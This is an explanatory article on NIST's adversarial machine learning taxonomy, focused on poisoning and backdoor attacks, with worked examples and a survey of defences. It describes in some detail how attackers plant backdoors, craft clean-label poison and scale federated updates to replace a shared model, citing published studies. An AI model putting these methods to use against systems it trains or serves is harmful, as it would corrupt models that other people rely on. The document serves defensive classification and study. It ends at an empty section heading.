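# NIST's taxonomy of poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2)

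## What the NIST report is and the terms it uses

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, is a report on deliberate attacks against machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. Its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The report names and defines each kind of attack, sorts the attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities, and describes known defences.

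Poisoning attacks, one large family in the report, take place while a model is still being trained. The attacker tampers with the data, the model's parameters or the training code. In backdoor poisoning, the model works normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The report also covers attacks on finished models, such as evasion (altering an input so that the model makes an error), theft of private information and, for chatbots and similar systems, prompt injection.

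The two final editions are labeled E2023 and E2025. NIST published the first in January 2024, despite its label, and the second in March 2025.

### Authors and editions

The project began as draft NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). Its lead author, Elham Tabassi, worked at NIST, and her four co-authors worked at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. The draft reviews more than a dozen survey papers and merges their categories into a scheme with three dimensions: attacks, defences and consequences. It treats consequences separately because the damage depends on the defences as well as the attack, and may not be what the attacker intended. Later versions dropped consequences as a dimension. Their dimensions all describe the attack, and defences appear as advice attached to each class of attack.

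The 2019 draft never became final. The comment period closed that December, and a year later NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was still reviewing the comments. NIST withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023 and published a replacement the same day. The replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), sorts attacks by learning method and stage, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Alina Oprea is at Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev is at NIST's Computer Security Division. They thanked commenters from the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's information security office and Google, among others. The introduction mentions large language models, but generative AI did not yet have its own part.

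The 2023 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), split the taxonomy into predictive and generative AI and made system type a fifth dimension. Its two new authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, worked at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. All four authors stayed on for the 2025 edition, by which time Fordyce and Anderson were at Cisco. They were joined by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. This edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) added an index that assigns each attack class a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. NIST also said in a bulletin to subscribers that it had updated and restructured the section on generative AI.

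### Status and scope

AI 100-2 is mainly a survey of published research, supplemented by conversations with experts and the authors' own work in the field. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024, so they did not try to be exhaustive and chose the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. An attack may therefore lack a class because researchers had not written much about it. Inclusion in the taxonomy is also not evidence that criminals use an attack, since much of the literature consists of laboratory demonstrations.

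The guidance is voluntary. According to a footnote in both editions, it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence, so a vendor's claim of "compliance with AI 100-2" means very little. The report also doesn't recommend a level of acceptable risk, because that depends too much on the application. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues put estimating likelihoods out of scope as well. An organisation can learn from the report what might happen to its model, but has to work out elsewhere how likely that is and how much risk to tolerate.

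The taxonomy excludes accidental flaws and ordinary cyberattacks on the computers around a model. If a spam filter blocks too much mail from one country because its developers collected unrepresentative examples, the filter is faulty, but nobody attacked it. If a thief uses a stolen password to read mail on the company's server, that is an ordinary cyberattack, which AI 100-2 leaves to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. But if the thief uses the same password to alter the filter itself, that step is model poisoning by NIST's definition, even if the break-in was conventional.

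### Basic terms, with a spam filter

Suppose a mail company wants to build a spam filter. It gathers 10,000 old messages, called the training data, and its staff give each one a label, either spam or legitimate. A simple filter stores one number per word, adds up the numbers for the words in a message, and sends the message to the spam folder if the total passes a threshold. The filter is the model, and the numbers are its parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the filter's results match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers call this supervised learning because the model learns from examples with known answers.

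In a made-up example, the threshold is 1.5 and the word "agenda" has a value of −1 because it mostly appears in legitimate office mail. An attacker sends the company many junk emails full of the word "agenda". Staff correctly mark them as spam, the emails enter the next round of training, and the value of "agenda" rises to 2. The word alone is then enough to send a message to the spam folder, unless other words lower the total. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest poisoning attacks to cybersecurity, with one in 2006 against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms and one in 2008 against spam classification.

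Instead of training a model from scratch, the company can download a language model that another firm has trained on a large amount of text (pre-training), then train it further on the 10,000 labelled messages (fine-tuning). This saves work, but the company inherits parameters it did not produce and cannot easily inspect.

Federated learning lets many participants, known as clients, train one shared model without pooling their data. For example, ten hospitals might want a common spam filter but not be allowed to show each other their mail. Each hospital trains the current filter on its own messages and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes, for example by averaging them, and sends the new filter back for another round. Because the server never receives the mail, it cannot check whether a client's changes came from honest training. According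 to Vassilev and colleagues, direct tampering with the model is most common in federated learning and in supply chain attacks, where the victim gets the model from someone else.

### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five criteria: the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They also discuss the kind of data (images, text, audio), but state that the taxonomy of predictive attacks does not depend on it.

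**System type.** Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, as the spam filter does. Generative AI produces content such as text or images. The two categories overlap because people also use generative models for predictive tasks. Both halves of the taxonomy may be relevant to a language model that a company has fine-tuned only to label mail.

An attack's **stage** is either training or deployment, when the finished model handles new inputs. For generative AI, the training stage usually includes both pre-training and fine-tuning, often done by different organisations.

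**Goal.** For predictive AI there are three.

- An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system's service. This is wider than the everyday meaning of an outage. A filter that runs all day but throws out half the legitimate mail is online and still unavailable in NIST's sense.
- An *integrity violation* makes the system fail at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants, for instance by letting one advertiser's spam through.
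- A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted information, either about the training data (was this message among the 10,000?) or about the model itself. Security engineers would normally say "confidentiality"; the authors keep "privacy" because their field does.

Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. For example, an attacker might try to get phishing letters from a writing assistant that refuses to compose them. This goal doesn't apply to the spam filter. The heading "abuse violations" appears in the 2023 edition but not in the 2025 edition.

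**Capabilities.** Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive AI. The spam filter examples in the table are illustrations.

| Capability | Meaning | With the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies some training samples | Sends messages that end up among the 10,000 |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Offers a doctored model for download, or sends false updates as one of the ten hospitals |
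| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Rewords a spam message until it passes |
| Label limit | The attacker does not control the labels of the training samples | Writes the messages, while the company's staff decide which are spam |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm, including third-party libraries | Slips a change into an open-source library that the company trains with |
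| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the predictions | Mails test messages to an account of their own and checks which arrive |

Unlike the other items on this list, the label limit restricts the attacker. It is included because some attacks work even under this restriction, as the flood of "agenda" messages did. An attack can also require several capabilities. To use a backdoor planted through the data, an attacker must control training data, to teach the model the pattern, and testing data, to show the model the pattern later.

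The list for generative AI is shorter. It keeps training data control, query access and model control, and adds *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use.

The report classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it queries.

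An attacker's knowledge and capability are easy to confuse. Someone who can read the filter's parameters but not change them has white-box or gray-box knowledge but no model control. They cannot poison the model directly, but they can design a much better evasion attack.

### Who uses the taxonomy

NIST itself provides the clearest example of AI 100-2 in use. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, covering things like access rights, logging and the origin of components. An overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to a particular situation, and NIST is writing a series of them for AI under the name COSAiS. In an outline for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) describes developing each overlay by mapping the 2025 taxonomy to controls, identifying the controls an organisation should already have in place, and tailoring controls to the use case. The proposed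 format for each control includes a field for the relevant attack code from the taxonomy. The 2025 edition is the only document listed as directly related work on the publications page of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

This is real use, but not independent adoption, because Vassilev is involved in both the report and the overlays. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) presented the overlays to the public in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*. The overlays are unfinished. NIST had planned public drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and final versions of the whole series in 2027. In late October 2026, the project's page still had the January outline and no mention of a later draft.

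NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more loosely connected to AI 100-2. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), sets out preliminary guidelines for managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems and for using AI in cyber defence. NIST (2026) listed AI 100-2 among its cybersecurity work on AI in slides for the January workshop, so the report is background reading for the profile but not necessarily its basis. In November 2026 NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft. The OECD's policy database also has an entry for the report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which came from a national contact point in May 2026. The entry records that the report exists but is not evidence that anyone applies it.

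These projects now have other names. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". COSAiS became COSIS, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and the profile became NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST did not change earlier publications, so AI 100-2 keeps its title.

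### Updates since March 2025

When NIST released the 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, it said it planned to update the report annually. NIST's page for that edition showed no successor in mid-November 2026, and no 2026 edition or public draft seems to exist as of December. The 2025 edition is therefore the current one, and its literature review is now more than a year and a half old.

NIST uploaded a new PDF of the report on 1 April 2025 with updated author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures for blind readers. On 3 June 2025 it reported an error on page x, which it plans to fix in a future revision. The index of attack codes begins on that page, so a code copied from there is worth checking against the section on that attack.

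## Classifying an attack on a predictive model

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal first. Someone investigating an incident usually learns the goal last, so it is easier to start from the evidence and ask three questions:

1. What did the attacker alter? It could be training samples, their labels, the model's parameters or the training code.
2. Which inputs does the finished model now get wrong? It could be most of them, a few that the attacker chose, or any input with a trigger.
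3. Which identifier in the 2025 edition matches those two answers?

The identifiers are grouped by the attacker's goal. Codes beginning NISTAML.01 cover availability, those beginning NISTAML.02 cover integrity, and those beginning NISTAML.05 cover the supply chain. Eight codes cover poisoning of predictive models. The 2023 edition has no identifiers, so anyone working from it can only use the class names.

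### A worked example

In this invented example, an online marketplace trains a model on 50,000 images to sort product photos into "allowed" and "prohibited". A seller of illegal knives gets 500 doctored images into the training set, 1% of the total. Each shows a knife, has a small green square in the corner and is falsely labeled "allowed".

The model sorts 94.8% of ordinary photos correctly, when a model trained on clean data would have sorted 95.0% correctly. Nobody notices the difference, and an investigator who measured only this accuracy would miss the attack. When the seller adds the green square to a photo of something prohibited, the model labels it "allowed" 97% of the time. The attacker altered samples and labels, and the errors occur when the trigger is present, so this is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023).

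Small changes to the story lead to different codes.

| Change to the example | Identifier | NIST's name |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 images show products that really are allowed, so their labels are true. The green square still works. | .021 | Clean-label backdoor |
| There is no green square. The model approves one knife photo that the attacker picked in advance and is otherwise as accurate as before. | .024 | Targeted poisoning |
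| There is no trigger, and accuracy falls to 60%. | .013 | Data poisoning (availability) |
| Ten marketplaces train the model by federated learning, and one sends false updates that plant the backdoor. | .026 | Model poisoning (integrity) |
| The marketplace gets its model from a supplier, who has altered the weights (parameters). | .051 | Model poisoning (supply chain) |

The other two identifiers are .011, for model poisoning that ruins accuracy in general, and .012, for clean-label poisoning. Tampering with training code has no identifier of its own. Vassilev and colleagues put one such attack, which manipulates the random numbers used in training, under .051. They discuss another, which changes the network's structure, under backdoor poisoning.

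### Availability poisoning

Label flipping is the crudest way to ruin a model. The attacker gives some training samples wrong labels without changing the samples themselves, and may have to mislabel a large share of the training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that random flips can do far less damage than well-chosen ones, but that finding the best set to flip is NP-hard, so attackers use approximations.

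Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker design the sample as well as mislabel it. Their victim was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin. The attack is an optimisation problem with two levels:

maximise L(V, θ\*) over x, where θ\* minimises ℒ(D ∪ {(x, y)}, θ) over θ

At the inner level, the victim trains normally, finding the parameters θ\* that minimize the loss (a measure of error) on its data D plus one poisoned sample x with the label y. At the outer level, the attacker chooses x to maximize the trained model's loss on separate validation data V. This is difficult because every change to x also changes θ\*.

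Biggio and colleagues solved this step by step. They copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and calculated how the trained model would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Then they moved the image a small step in the most damaging direction, retrained the model, and repeated the process until the gain became negligible. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per run. A 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it looked more like a 1. In the runs they showed, a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error rate from flipping the label alone.

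One image in a hundred is a much bigger share than one in 50,000, and the attacker knew the victim's training data, an assumption Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic. The study is better evidence of the extra damage crafted samples do compared with random mistakes than of how few samples would ruin a modern model.

Availability attacks are also hard to hide from a buyer. Cinà and colleagues point out that a visibly inaccurate model trained by an outside contractor would fail the customer's validation check. A general loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the victim collected poisoned data, although a supplier could still be responsible.

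### Targeted poisoning

Suppose a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, but it can send mail that ends up in the filter's training data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why an attacker might poison a model to change its answer on one input. The paper also assumes that an honest expert labels every training sample.

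Their method, feature collision, exploits how a neural network represents an image internally. Its last layer decides between classes using a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute. Call this list f(x) for an image x. The attacker has a target image t, say a fish, and wants the model to call it a dog. They take an ordinary photo b of a dog and search for a poisoned image p:

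p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the fish. The second keeps the pixels of p close to those of the dog photo, and β sets how strictly. A person sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". Training then moves the model's boundary between the classes so that p falls on the dog side. Because the fish has almost the same features, it falls on the dog side too.

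Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target image and one poisoned image added to the training data, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a different network, the features changed and a single poisoned image no longer worked. They then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes a stronger attack that works without the blended copy, which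 the feature-collision attack in *Poison Frogs!* needed when all the layers were retrained.

The marketplace's knife photo would be a similar case. Inspecting the photo itself would reveal no sign of the attack, because the attacker changed only the training images.

### Backdoor poisoning

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes what Vassilev and colleagues call the first backdoor poisoning attack. In the simplest experiment, Gu and colleagues copied some images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies false labels. The trained model classified unaltered digits normally but misclassified those with the bright pixel or pattern.

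The experiments covered all 90 ways of making the model mistake one digit for another. With the trigger present, the model gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a test set without the trigger could not have exposed the attack.

Gu and colleagues then trained a traffic sign detector on US road images, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. All three versions classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. One also misclassified a real stop sign near their office this way when it had a yellow Post-it note on it. Average accuracy on clean images was 87–90%, compared with 90% for the model without a backdoor. But in the bomb version, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which the average didn't show, so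 an investigator should check each class separately.

Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model whose trigger caused random errors and retrained it using only clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The same trigger reduced the accuracy of a model without the backdoor only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

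These attacks required false labels, which a careful reviewer might spot. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker can put the trigger on images that already belong to the desired class, such as permitted products in the marketplace example. The model can recognise most of those images without the trigger, so training does less to make it rely on the trigger. This is probably part of the reason clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples, a pattern Vassilev and colleagues note. Some attackers avoid this problem by combining a trigger with feature collision.

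### Model poisoning

In federated learning, a malicious client can tamper directly with the update it sends instead of with its training data. The server averages the clients' updates, so if one of ten hospitals sends a false change to a shared spam filter, averaging dilutes the change to a tenth of its strength. To counter this, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, had the attacker multiply the change before sending it, a technique they named model replacement.

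The server computes the new shared model from the old one, G, by adding a fraction of every client's change:

G_new = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here Lᵢ is client i's model, n is the number of participants and η sets how far the shared model moves in each round. An attacker who wants the result to be their own model X sends

L = G + (n/η)(X − G)

The factor n/η undoes the server's scaling. It equals 10 when ten hospitals take part and the server takes a plain average. The honest hospitals' changes are still in the sum, but late in training they are small and largely cancel each other out, as *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) explains.

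Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on a model that suggests the next word as people type. The attacker wanted it to complete certain sentences with a chosen word. Compromising 8 of 80,000 participants was enough to make the model do so half the time. An attacker who poisoned only the participants' data needed 400 for the same result. A single attacker in a single round could bring the backdoor to 100% accuracy, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, models lose most such backdoors unless the compromised participants keep taking part.

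### Three real cases

Vassilev and colleagues describe three incidents outside the laboratory but do not assign them codes. The codes depend heavily on details that public accounts leave out.

**Tay** was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from its conversations, users taught it offensive statements, and Microsoft took it down within about a day. The attackers altered training data and used no trigger or chosen input, which points to NISTAML.013. It is less clear whether the goal was to violate availability or integrity, since Tay was still answering people. The report covers the case under predictive AI, although Tay generated text. The index for generative AI lists .013 under both availability and integrity, so the code is the same for either goal.

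**The Gmail spam filter** came under several large attacks at about the same time. The attackers sent millions of emails to retrain the filter so that it would let their other malicious mail through. That is an integrity goal, and code .024 fits if the filter failed only on the attackers' kind of mail. If it became worse at sorting mail in general, the code would be .013. Vassilev and colleagues give no error rates that would show which happened.

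**VirusTotal** is a service that analyses suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. The best code is again .024, because the failure affected one chosen group. Code .012 is also defensible, because the labels on such platforms typically come from antivirus tools and the attacker probably did not control them.

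All three systems kept learning from material that strangers sent in after release, so they were still in NIST's training stage even though they were already in use.

### Where the categories overlap

NIST defines availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning by their effect on the finished model, but model poisoning by the attacker's method, so one attack can belong to two classes. *BadNets* is the standard example of backdoor poisoning (.023), but it also fits .051 because the attacker in that study is a dishonest trainer or supplier. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack is model poisoning (.026) by its method and backdoor poisoning (.023) by its effect. In both cases it makes sense to record both codes. For the marketplace, .051 would identify the supplier as the problem, and testers would know from .023 to look for a trigger.

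Model poisoning has three identifiers, which makes classification even harder. Identifiers .011 and .026 differ in the attacker's goal, while .051 concerns where the model came from. A supplier's model that has lost most of its accuracy could therefore be classified as .011 or .051.

Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, with the same identifier, .012. Their text under that identifier describes attacks that degrade a model generally. They discuss Shafahi and colleagues' method under .024, which is the more precise identifier for it.

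This double entry is on page x, where NIST has acknowledged an error. Vassilev and colleagues' planning note does not describe the error and refers readers to a separate list of potential updates. The double entry may be the error, but the main diagram of attacks also shows clean-label poisoning under both goals, so the double entry may well be deliberate. Writing the class name and goal next to the code avoids most of the risk.

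Backdoor poisoning (.023) and targeted poisoning (.024) can also be hard to tell apart. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, which respond to a naturally occurring feature, so the attacker doesn't have to modify the input. For example, a model might classify every purple car as a bird. Vassilev and colleagues also place attacks on a subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features, under .024. If the subpopulation is purple cars, .023 and .024 describe the same result.

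A workable test for a trigger is whether the attacker could add the feature to an input at will. By this test, a sticker is a trigger, a bank customer's age is not, and purple paint is somewhere in between.

In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues defined an availability attack as an indiscriminate attempt to break down the model's performance. The 2025 definition instead refers to "timely and reliable access". The marketplace's 60% model answers every request on time, so the attack on it fits the new definition only if "reliable" includes being accurate. The 2025 section on poisoning still describes availability attacks as indiscriminate degradation, so .013 remains the correct code.

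The new wording better suits what Cinà and colleagues call sponge poisoning, an attack that makes a model slower rather than less accurate, but no code quite fits it. NISTAML.014 covers attacks on speed and energy use, but Vassilev and colleagues describe those as made through queries to a finished model.

The examples in AI 100-2 do not always fit either definition. Its examples of availability attacks include poisoning detectors in industrial control systems so that later attacks go unnoticed. Making a detector miss what the attacker wants it to miss would normally count as an integrity violation.

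### The framework behind NIST's classes

Vassilev and colleagues credit Cinà and colleagues with inspiring their classification of poisoning attacks, and Alina Oprea is an author of both works. The earlier framework has only three classes: indiscriminate (NIST's availability poisoning), targeted and backdoor. It treats the attacker's route separately, according to whether the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes one, or outsources all of the training. *BadNets* is therefore a backdoor attack in the outsourced setting, with no need to choose between two classes.

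Cinà and colleagues also record whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, a distinction NIST's codes do not make. Gu and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on traffic sign recognition.

The older scheme handles the overlaps discussed here more cleanly. But its main classification covers centralised training, where one party runs the process, and leaves out federated learning. NIST also had to classify false updates from clients, and giving them a separate class puts those attacks next to the defences designed for them.

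In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) told a software supply chain forum that the index of codes lets people refer to attacks and defences precisely, and should help with teaching and building products that check compliance. Such a product would need a rule for attacks that fit two codes, but neither the index nor the section on poisoning gives one.

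## Choosing defences and judging whether they work

The attack code also narrows the choice of defence, because Vassilev and colleagues list defences separately for each class of attack. The defender's access limits the choice further. A developer who collected the training data can clean it, while a company that downloaded a finished model can only examine the model.

| Stage | Defence | Main use | What the defender needs |
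|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data sanitisation | Availability (.013) and backdoor poisoning (.023) | The training data |
| During training | Trimmed loss | Availability poisoning | Control of training |
| During training | Voting ensembles | Availability and backdoor poisoning | Control of training and many models |
| During training | Differential privacy | Targeted poisoning (.024) | Control of training |
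| During training | Filtering client updates | Model poisoning (.011, .026) | Control of the central server |
| Before release | Performance metrics | Availability poisoning | Clean test data |
| Before release | Trigger reconstruction and model inspection | Backdoors | The finished model |
| Before release | Pruning or retraining | Backdoors already found | The model and usually some clean data |
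| After an incident | Poison tracing | Poisoned training data | The original training data |

### Before training: cleaning the data

Data sanitisation removes suspicious samples from the training set. Sanitisation methods all rely on poisoned samples differing from clean ones, but they test for different signs.

In the Region of Non-Interest method, the developer trains the model with and without a given sample, and discards the sample if it lowers accuracy. This can catch samples meant to ruin a model, but it is slow, since each of 50,000 images needs its own comparison. Later methods reduced the computation. Backdoor samples are likely to pass this test. In the marketplace example, all 500 doctored images together lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so leaving out any one of them would make no visible difference.

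Outlier detection discards samples that lie unusually far from others with the same label. Samples with flipped labels often do. For example, a knife marked "allowed" lies far from the lamps and towels that share its label. Clean-label poison is harder to find because the label matches the picture.

Activation clustering applies a similar idea to the values inside a neural network. The developer trains a first model on the suspect data, records its internal values for every image, and groups the images under each label by those values. The marketplace's "allowed" images might split into a large group of ordinary products and a small group of knives with green squares. The developer can then remove the small group and train again.

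According to Vassilev and colleagues, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. An attacker must therefore choose between a more reliable attack and a less visible one. They also cite Severi and colleagues, who found that activation clustering and a related outlier test were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

### During training: limiting the influence of each sample

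A trimmed loss defends against availability poisoning by leaving out the samples that the current model fits worst, on the assumption that poisoned samples tend to produce large errors. It may not stop a backdoor, because a network that learns the trigger quickly will fit the poisoned samples well, and trimming will then remove difficult clean samples instead.

Another option is to train several models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Deep Partition Aggregation is a certified form of this defence, with one model trained on each non-overlapping slice of the training set. A sample's content determines its slice, so adding or removing one sample changes only one slice and at most one vote.

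Suppose 250 models vote on a photo of a traffic sign. "Stop" gets 160 votes, "speed limit" gets 60, and other labels share the remaining 30. An attacker who adds or removes one training sample can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 100 by two. After 49 such changes, "stop" still wins by 111 to 109, but a fiftieth could produce a tie. Adding or removing up to 49 samples therefore cannot change the result, whatever the samples contain. Altering an existing sample counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers only 24 altered samples.

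The guarantee also holds for only one photo at a time, and a photo with a closer vote gets a weaker guarantee. It means only that this amount of poison could not have changed the label, which may still be wrong. Another drawback of slicing is that each model learns from less data. With 50,000 training images, each of the 250 models gets just 200. The knife seller's 500 doctored images would be about ten times as many as a guarantee of 49 covers.

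Vassilev and colleagues added certified defences as a separate category in the 2025 edition's section on backdoors. Besides Deep Partition Aggregation, they list BagFlip, which adds noise to both training and test samples, and FCert, which is designed for models that learn a new task from a few examples. The 2023 edition had mentioned voting ensembles and a certificate against label flipping. Extending such guarantees to more complex models and several kinds of data remains a research problem, especially for very large models.

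Differential privacy limits how much any one training sample can affect the result. Its original purpose is to stop people from learning about individual records, but the same limit applies to a poisoned record. Training becomes partly random, and for any outcome:

probability with the sample ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. With ε = 0.5, one sample can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a model trained on clean data had a 0.1% chance of approving a particular knife photo, one poisoned sample could raise this to at most 0.165%.

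For k samples the factor becomes e^(kε). For ten samples it is e^5, or about 148, so the chance of approving the photo could reach 14.8%. With 14 samples the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases. A real attack may achieve much less, but a developer can't rely on that.

In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues warned that this protection weakens when an attack uses several poisoned samples. The matching passage of the 2025 edition omits the warning and mentions only the loss of accuracy, so anyone who reads only the current edition could easily overestimate the defence. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images to attack a fully retrained network, far more than ε = 0.5 can meaningfully protect against. Organisations also often choose a much larger ε to keep their results useful. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the 2020 US census release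 used an ε of 19.61. By the formula above, that value allows a factor of more than 300 million for a single record.

In federated learning, the server must judge the clients' updates without seeing their data. Many rules for combining updates are meant to identify and exclude malicious ones, but attackers can evade them with an update that plants the backdoor and still resembles the honest updates. The server can also cap the size of each update (clipping) and add noise. Clipping directly hinders model replacement, which relies on oversized updates. But Vassilev and colleagues caution that clipping and differential privacy usually lower accuracy and do not fully prevent model poisoning.

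None of these methods helps much if the attacker controls the training code. Vassilev and colleagues suggest adapting program verification techniques from cryptography, but the randomness in machine learning makes this difficult. They call supply chain model poisoning a critical open problem.

### Before release: testing and repairing the model

Ordinary performance tests usually expose availability poisoning, but only after the developer has paid for training, so Vassilev and colleagues prefer to prevent the attack earlier. The same tests miss a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs, like the one in the marketplace's model.

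Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. In Neural Cleanse, the first method of this kind, the defender takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the patch is probably a trigger and the label is the attacker's target. This comparison needs a reasonable number of labels, so the marketplace's two are too few.

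Trigger reconstruction generally depends on the trigger being a fixed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues expect it to have trouble with semantic triggers, such as purple paint on a car, and functional triggers, which spread across the whole image or change with the input.

Model inspection looks for signs of a backdoor in the network itself. In Meta Neural Trojan Detection, the defender trains thousands of models, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The method works on models trained on images, speech, text or tabular data. However, training so many models takes a lot of computation, and the classifier will probably do worse on backdoors unlike the ones the defender planted.

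A defender who finds a backdoor can prune the network by removing neurons linked to the trigger, or retrain it on clean data. Neither is certain to remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining on Swedish traffic signs, and later researchers designed "latent" backdoors to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers.

### After an incident: tracing the poison

Poison forensics traces an attack on the deployed model back to the training samples responsible. The marketplace could use it to trace one wrongly approved knife to the seller's 500 images. Vassilev and colleagues present it as an extra layer behind the other defences.

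Tracing an attack back to poisoned training samples only helps if someone has noticed the attack and the developer has kept the training data. A company that bought its model usually doesn't have that data. If a supplier edited the parameters directly, there may be no poisoned samples to find.

### Two theoretical limits

Vassilev and colleagues cite two results on what defences cannot do. The first, by Jagielski and colleagues, concerns attacks on a subpopulation. The 2025 edition calls it an impossibility result but does not state its assumptions, which matter a lot. Roughly, the proof assumes that the data is a mixture of separate groups and that the model's answer for each group depends only on the training samples from that group.

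Suppose a bank's training data includes 20 customers of a certain kind, and an attacker adds 30 similar records with the opposite label. Most of the records for that group are now false, and the other groups provide no evidence about which labels are correct. A learning method that uses only this data can't reliably recover the right answer. The smaller the group, the fewer records the attacker needs. Defences that use outside information, such as a record of who supplied each sample, might still work.

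The second result, by Khaddaj and colleagues, is that defenders cannot distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features of the data without assuming something about the attack. For example, a green square that always appears with the label "allowed" looks statistically the same as a brand logo that appears only on permitted products. The model should learn the logo but not the square, and the difference between them is where they came from.

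Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, then search for the training samples that contain it and remove them. The assumption fails if the logo is a stronger feature than the square. Vassilev and colleagues list this method under trigger reconstruction, but it fits better under sanitisation because it removes training samples. A buyer who has only the finished model cannot use this method.

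### TrojAI: detecting backdoors in finished models

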